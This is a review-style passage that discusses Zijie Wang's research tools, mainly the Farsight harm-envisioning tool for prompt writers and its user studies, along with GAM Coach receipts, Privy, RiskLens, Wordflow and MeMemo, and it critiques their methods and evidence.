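The bank may replace its model while an applicant is still working through a plan, so GAM Coach provides a receipt with the date, the applicant's original data, the chosen plans and a code that identifies the exact model. The bank signs the receipt digitally so that the applicant can prove it is genuine. Wang and colleagues took the idea from Wachter and colleagues, who proposed the receipt as a contract guaranteeing approval. The signature proves what the bank offered, but only a contract or a law can force the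 bank to honor the offer. Banks sometimes have good reasons to change a model, so an expiry date would be a reasonable compromise. The prototype runs entirely in the user's browser, but a real bank would have to sign receipts on its own server, because anyone who obtained its signing key could forge them.

A second problem is that GAM Coach's advice follows the model's patterns, which may not be causal. Applied to the unedited pneumonia model, the same search could recommend getting asthma. GAM Coach also treats inputs as independent, although using less of one's available credit can change one's credit score. If the bank honors the receipt, Eve gets her loan whether or not having a mortgage makes her more likely to repay. If the mortgage doesn't make her more likely to repay, she may end up with a debt she can't afford. Wang and colleagues leave modeling the causal links between inputs to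 future work, and Wang told Georgia Tech that the tool would need guidance from financial and legal experts before real use.

Applicants might also game the model, for instance by opening more credit cards to raise their scores without becoming safer borrowers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a bank could block such changes from the plans. That is only a partial fix, because GAM Coach also lets users drag a slider to see how any input affects their score, and the bank would have to restrict that too. They also argue that this exposure would push lenders to build better models. This is the stronger reply, since an input that people can easily manipulate is a poor basis for lending. But a lender could also avoid the exposure by not offering the tool.

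## Farsight and tools for people who write prompts, 2022–2024

GAM Changer helps only teams that decide to inspect their models, and many developers never look for such a tool. In the last part of his thesis, Wang addresses this problem, arguing that more people will adopt responsible AI practices if these are built into the software they already use. Responsible AI means finding, reducing and documenting the harms of AI systems during development. In Georgia Tech's *New Tool Teaches Responsible AI Practices When Using Large Language Models* (2024), Wang said that people often find workshops and online videos on the subject tedious and lack the time or incentive to use them.

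Data scientists do much of their work in computational notebooks, but researchers often publish visual tools as separate web pages. *NOVA* (Wang, Munechika and colleagues, 2022) describes how to convert such a page into a widget that runs inside a notebook. A follow-up survey, *SuperNOVA* (2023), classifies 163 notebook visualization tools by features such as their intended users and whether they can send information back to the notebook. Wang later used NOVA to bring Farsight into notebooks.

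### What prompt writers think about

Farsight is for AI prototypers, people with or without technical training who draft AI applications by writing prompts. It helps them list who a planned application could hurt, and how, before anyone builds it. This process is called harm envisioning.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) began with ten Google employees who used an internal tool for writing prompts. Each brought a recent prompt, explained how they had worked on it, and tried rough prototypes of the new tool. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while prompting, but none of the other six did. One software engineer admitted to using compliance tools, such as checklists, only when forced to, and found harms hard to imagine because "you don't really know how your tool could be used".

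The participants also rated the design ideas out of 5. Adding and editing use cases and exporting the results scored highest, at 4.2. A warning symbol and a list of related incidents scored only 3.3, although these were the features that would reach people who weren't looking for help. An animated assistant like Microsoft's Clippy scored 2.8. The team kept the symbol and the incidents but made them unobtrusive.

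### One prompt through Farsight

Wang and colleagues explain the finished tool with an invented user, Rosa, the only English teacher at an under-resourced school in Vietnam. She writes a prompt asking a language model for feedback on student essays. When she runs it, Farsight converts the prompt into an embedding and compares it with embeddings of 3,474 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. McGregor modeled the database on the aviation industry's, so that companies would stop repeating one another's mistakes (*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020).

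Farsight scores each report by its cosine similarity to the prompt, which is 1 minus the cosine distance that the DiffusionDB team used, so a higher score means the texts are more alike. It treats a report as irrelevant below 0.69, remotely relevant from 0.69 to 0.75, and moderately relevant above 0.75. A symbol above the prompt shows the number of remotely relevant reports in orange and moderately relevant ones in red, and becomes more conspicuous as the alert level rises.

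The paper's main text calls the two cutoffs distances, but they only make sense as similarities. With distances, the reports least like the prompt would count as the most relevant. The appendix uses both words, but its procedure also suggests similarities. The researchers took 1,000 real prompts from Google employees, found each prompt's maximum score against all the reports, and set the cutoffs at the 20th and 70th percentiles of those maximums. The maximum identifies the closest report only if the scores are similarities.

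This procedure also determines how often the alert appears. About 80% of the sampled prompts would match at least one report, and about 30% would match at least one closely enough to show red. Those shares depend on the team's cutoffs and don't measure how many of the prompts were dangerous.

Rosa clicks the symbol, and a sidebar opens with up to 30 related headlines. Most of the articles are about students using AI to cheat, which is not quite her situation. Below them, a language model generates ways people might use her application, each with a possible harm. The sidebar sorts these into intended uses, high-stakes uses such as medicine or law, and misuse. In one that fits well, teachers use the tool to give feedback, and students feel the feedback is impersonal.

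Another button opens the Harm Envisioner, where Rosa first corrects a generated summary of her prompt. The summary becomes the root of a tree that branches into uses, then the people affected by each use, and then harms to those people. By default, the tool offers six uses, with five groups of people for each use and one harm per group, or 30 harms. Rosa can edit or delete any entry and have the model regenerate everything below it. She can also change a harm's category and rate its severity. Empty boxes show short questions to prompt her own ideas.

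She deletes a suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs. After reading the question "increased labor?", she realizes that checking the AI's feedback could take longer than grading the essays herself, so she adds that harm. She then drops the project and exports the tree as a document to discuss with colleagues. Real users in the later study were less decisive, and Wang and colleagues mention one participant who would reconsider whether the AI feature was worth developing.

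### Testing Farsight with 42 people

For the main evaluation, the team recruited 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each had up to ten minutes to list possible harms of an email summarizer without help. They then spent up to 25 minutes on a toxicity classifier with one of three tools, and afterwards listed the harms of an article summarizer on their own. The researchers randomly assigned 14 people to each tool for the middle task:

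| Tool | What it offers | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Alert, sidebar and editable tree | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | Alert and sidebar only | +3.00 |
| Envisioning Guide | Document with Microsoft's harm-modeling questions and a list of 20 kinds of harm | −0.14 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Practice alone probably does not explain them, since the guide's users had the same practice and did not improve. But the researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero and did not compare the groups' changes directly. Three people listed fewer harms after using the guide, and Wang and colleagues suspect it had tired them. If so, part of the gap between the groups comes from fatigue caused by the guide, not from skills people learned from Farsight.

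Wang and colleagues write that the full tool outperformed the lighter one "across all measures", but their table shows that people who used the lighter version improved slightly more. The study therefore gives no reason to think that editing a tree helps people list more harms later. The tree may have changed what participants thought about. After using the full version, more of them considered people indirectly affected by a feature, and harms that follow from other harms. With all three tools, participants shifted from asking how the feature might fail to asking who would use it and for what.

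Twenty-eight participants also tried a second tool, this time on a math tutor. With either version of Farsight, they listed about four more harms than with the guide. They could keep harms written by the language model if they agreed with them, which makes that advantage less impressive. Some participants built on the model's suggestions. One saw that online moderators might use the toxicity classifier and that hate groups might use it to find recruits, then combined the two and added that moderators could receive death threats.

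The same 28 people rated both versions of Farsight significantly easier to use than the guide. They also found the full version more helpful than the guide and the lighter version more enjoyable. For each significant difference, a randomly chosen rating of Farsight had a more than 70% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the guide. Participants especially liked the tree and gave the incident headlines relatively low ratings, partly because the articles took time to read. Their ratings may have been generous because the tool was made at their own company.

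None of this directly tests the claim that people adopt responsible AI practices when these are part of their usual software. The participants used Farsight because the researchers assigned it. Unlike the guide, Farsight both appeared beside the prompt and generated examples with AI, so the study cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A better test would offer the same content inside the prompting tool to some people and on a separate page to others, then track for several months who opened it and what they changed.

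Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people from one company and measured unaided performance only once, right after participants used the tool. They call for longer studies and for participants with less technical experience, such as teachers and writers. The study included no one from that group, to which Rosa belongs.

### Were the extra harms worth finding?

Participants listed 989 harms in the sessions, or 895 without duplicates. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe the harms were. Three raters scored each harm from 1 to 4 without knowing which tool the participant had used. Average likelihood and severity did not change significantly after participants used any of the tools, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed consistent.

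The ratings are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The team measured agreement between each pair of raters with weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

O is the share of harms that received score i from one rater and j from the other, and E is the share expected by chance. Squaring the difference makes a disagreement between 1 and 4 count nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.11 and 0.10.

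One participant, for example, suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3. Ratings that vary this much could easily hide a real improvement or decline in quality.

Wang and colleagues respond that people's backgrounds shape what they see as harmful, so recruiting more or better raters would not remove the disagreement. They want future studies to involve people whom an application might affect. The point about backgrounds is a good argument against expecting a single correct score. It does not show that the extra harms were useful, and they call the ratings only "an initial step".

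### An alert based on the news

The alert symbol has a related problem, because it depends on how closely a prompt resembles past reports. AI incident databases draw mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A harmless prompt on a heavily reported subject could therefore trigger the alert, while a dangerous new use might not.

The collection also depends on who contributes and what they look for. By 2024, 96 named contributors had submitted more than 3,300 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Atherton's (2026) review of new entries describes how editorial work can produce pronounced clusters, such as a recent concentration of reporting from Kosovo. The database had numbered only 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026, so many incidents have more than one report. Since Farsight counts reports,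 one widely covered incident can raise the alert several times.

Wang and colleagues call the count a proxy and say that measuring the risk of such applications remains an open problem. Developers can adjust the cutoffs, but that changes only how similar a report must be. In the study, the math tutor prompt brought up articles about chatbots inventing facts, which some participants found too general to help. For the toxicity classifier, Farsight often showed a report of bias in software that detects emotion in text, a connection that some participants saw at once and others overlooked.

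The headlines are good examples, and readers can judge whether they apply. The symbol gives less information, and people might take a neutral symbol to mean that the prompt is safe. They may also learn to ignore alerts if most ordinary prompts trigger one.

### From harms to remedies

Participants' main complaint was that Farsight did not tell them what to do about the harms it pointed out. One felt anxious about misuse they could not stop. Another warned that people have a limited "empathy quota", so worrying about these harms could draw effort away from more useful work. Wang and colleagues reply that there is no settled way yet to mitigate the harms of applications built on language models. After the study, they added links to existing safety resources to the exported document. They also urge designers of future tools to make warnings actionable.

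*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied that advice to privacy. The first prototype used Farsight's sequence of uses, stakeholders and harms. Eleven practitioners tried it and asked for help ranking the risks and deciding what to do about them, so the final version helps with both. It gives users questions about possible remedies to answer themselves, such as how to let students delete data about their learning.

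The team randomly assigned 24 practitioners to use either a version with a language model or a document with the same steps and no AI. Thirteen outside privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version produced them. On a scale from 1 to 6, the risks identified with the AI version averaged 5.09 for relevance, compared with 4.06 for the document. The plans for addressing those risks scored 4.37 with the AI version and 3.35 with the document. The practitioners rated the two versions about equally usable and useful.

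This study's evidence on the quality of the results is stronger than Farsight's, because the experts were independent and the two versions differed mainly in the AI assistance. It also shows that AI suggestions can help in a separate tool, so Farsight's advantage over the guide may come less from its place beside the prompt than Wang's argument implies. However, the experts judged work done with the AI's help, and the study did not measure what people could do without it afterwards.

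In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) worked on the incident search. Their tool compares a planned product with past incidents on eight features, including the type of technology, the field and the intended users, and combines the matches with text similarity. This should help when two cases are alike but their descriptions differ. The tool then generates scenarios and suggests remedies. In a test against a generic baseline, a language model preferred RiskLens's choice of incidents in 86.2% of comparisons. The researchers had also trained the ranking on scores from a language model, GPT-4o, so the result reflects AI judgments of relevance more than human ones, although they checked a sample against people's opinions.

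They also observed 21 people using RiskLens. The participants looked for details that the eight features missed, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, so the team added 13 more features.

*Responsible Prompting Recommendation*, by another group, describes a system that makes suggestions while people are still writing a prompt. Its developers interviewed 10 IT professionals and then held 20 sessions with users.

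### Wordflow and MeMemo

Wang's other tools from 2024 help people write and run prompts in the browser. *Wordflow* (2024) presents an open-source text editor in which people can create prompts, run them on their own writing and share them with others. Someone who struggles to write a good prompt can start from another person's. The paper calls this social prompt engineering and illustrates it with two usage scenarios. Wang and colleagues also name Wordflow among the prompting tools that could host Farsight.

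MeMemo is a library that lets developers store embeddings in the browser's built-in database and find the ones closest to a query. An application can use it to look up relevant passages in a person's notes and add them to a prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Comparing a query with every stored embedding is slow in a large collection, so MeMemo uses HNSW, a method that links each embedding to some of its neighbors and follows the links toward the best matches. HNSW is faster but can miss the closest embedding.

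*MeMemo* (2024) describes the library as the first to bring this kind of search to browsers, and stresses privacy because the collection can stay on the user's device. But if the language model runs elsewhere, the passages that MeMemo retrieves leave the device as part of the prompt.
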